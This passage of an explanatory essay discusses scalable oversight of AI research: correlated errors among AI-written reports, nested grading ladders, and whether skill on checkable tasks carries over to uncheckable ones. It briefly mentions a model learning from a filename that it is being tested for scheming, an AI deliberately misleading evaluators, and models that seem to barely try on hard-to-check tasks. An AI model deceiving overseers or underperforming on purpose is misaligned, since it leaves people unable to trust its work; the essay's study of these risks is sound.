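AI systems may also make unfamiliar mistakes. An AI system working as a researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it. This example is plausible, but it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

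Future arguments may use concepts that people can't follow, or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from more material than anyone could read. Current experiments provide little direct evidence about such arguments, because researchers mostly test questions they can answer themselves.

Finally, errors may be correlated because AI systems share training data and methods. Multiple-choice tests provide good evidence of this, since models that are wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about combining many pieces of evidence, each of which may be sound on its own.

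Suppose ten AI-written reports all conclude that renters will lose access, and each is twice as likely to reach that conclusion if it is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, they raise the probability from 50% to 99.9%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how foreign governments behave, and there is a 20% chance the theory is worthless. If it is, the reports provide no information and the probability stays at 50%. Taking both possibilities into account, the overall probability is about 90%, so the chance of being wrong is roughly 100 times as high as it first appeared.

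A coherence check can't reveal the shared assumption, and neither can ten separate reviews that each approve one report. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight methods also lack a good way to recombine such evidence. They suggest having one AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another AI can predict the original conclusions from the new studies. People would have less to check, but the condensed studies could preserve the original mistakes.

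Researchers in many sciences eventually correct their errors by trying again. Safety researchers may not get that chance if an error leads to the release of a dangerous system, and a government that spends an extra £300 million on a computing centre can't easily reverse its decision either.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The optimistic reply is that judges don't need to match an adviser to recognise good work. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, is doing very good philosophy than to write philosophy at his level.

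The essay proposes a ladder based on this idea. Philosophers grade AI systems' reasoning, regardless of whether they agree with its conclusions, and developers use the grades to produce systems slightly better than the philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation. This is a form of nested oversight, so mistakes can accumulate. If each of ten steps succeeded 90% of the time, the whole ladder would succeed only 35% of the time.

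Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the ability to recognise good philosophy may at some point no longer exceed the ability to produce it. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might also reason equally well and never agree. The essay suggests trusting conclusions that different systems agree on, but systems trained on similar text can agree for reasons unrelated to truth.

Others reply that people only need to judge work at roughly their own level for now. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers only need to build an AI that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are. That AI can then take over the work of aligning a superintelligence. Researchers could still read and understand its work, because it would be at a human level and in their own field. Carlsmith also aims for AI at the level of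 top human experts, and thinks its research is substantially easier to evaluate than strongly superhuman work.

A commenter on Leike's essay objects that every part of a research project involves small judgements, so reviewers can't isolate and check them all. Leike responds that most of them don't matter much, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for a while, so they can correct shared errors as they find them. This works only if reviewers notice the errors, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt they will.

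The evidence favours the optimists where the judge can check individual steps. Proof-checking software can verify every line of a mathematical proof, even one that nobody using the software could have found. Critics also helped weaker judges evaluate code in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is much less favourable to the optimists when judges assess whole pieces of work. In TASTE, researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, even though none of the proposals was superhuman.

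### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

If judges can't evaluate an adviser's answer to a question, they can check how well the same adviser does on questions they can evaluate. Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation largely as a question of *generalisation*, meaning whether behaviour on tasks with strong checks predicts behaviour on tasks with weak ones. He suggests studying this through behavioural experiments and by examining models' internal workings. An AI that deliberately misled people could distort both kinds of evidence, so he thinks researchers also need ways to detect such deception.

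Bentham's Bulldog describes a more specific plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which does best on questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that system the questions whose answers nobody can check.

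The plan could fail if different subjects require different ways of reasoning. Preferring simple theories that fit the data might work well in physics, while ethics might also depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can directly measure how well a skill has carried over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. They also don't accept good AI writing as evidence of generalisation, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers train models on those judgements.

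So far the results are mixed. Carlsmith considers leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and Bentham's Bulldog gives a similar assessment. But in Cooper and colleagues' tests, extra reasoning hardly improved models' ratings of critiques. Redwood Research describes models that seem to barely try on very hard-to-check conceptual and writing tasks. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite months of work. His team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers. If so, those tasks are a poor test of methods meant to improve reasoning.

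The government can collect evidence about its adviser by recording every near-term question on which the adviser and the panel disagree. Suppose 100 of these resolve and the adviser was right on 70. If its advantage carries over fully to long-range questions, officials should start out 70% confident in the adviser when it disagrees with the panel on one. If there is only a 50% chance that the advantage carries over, and otherwise the two sides are equally likely to be right, officials should start out 60% confident. The results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament give officials little reason to assume that the advantage carries over fully.
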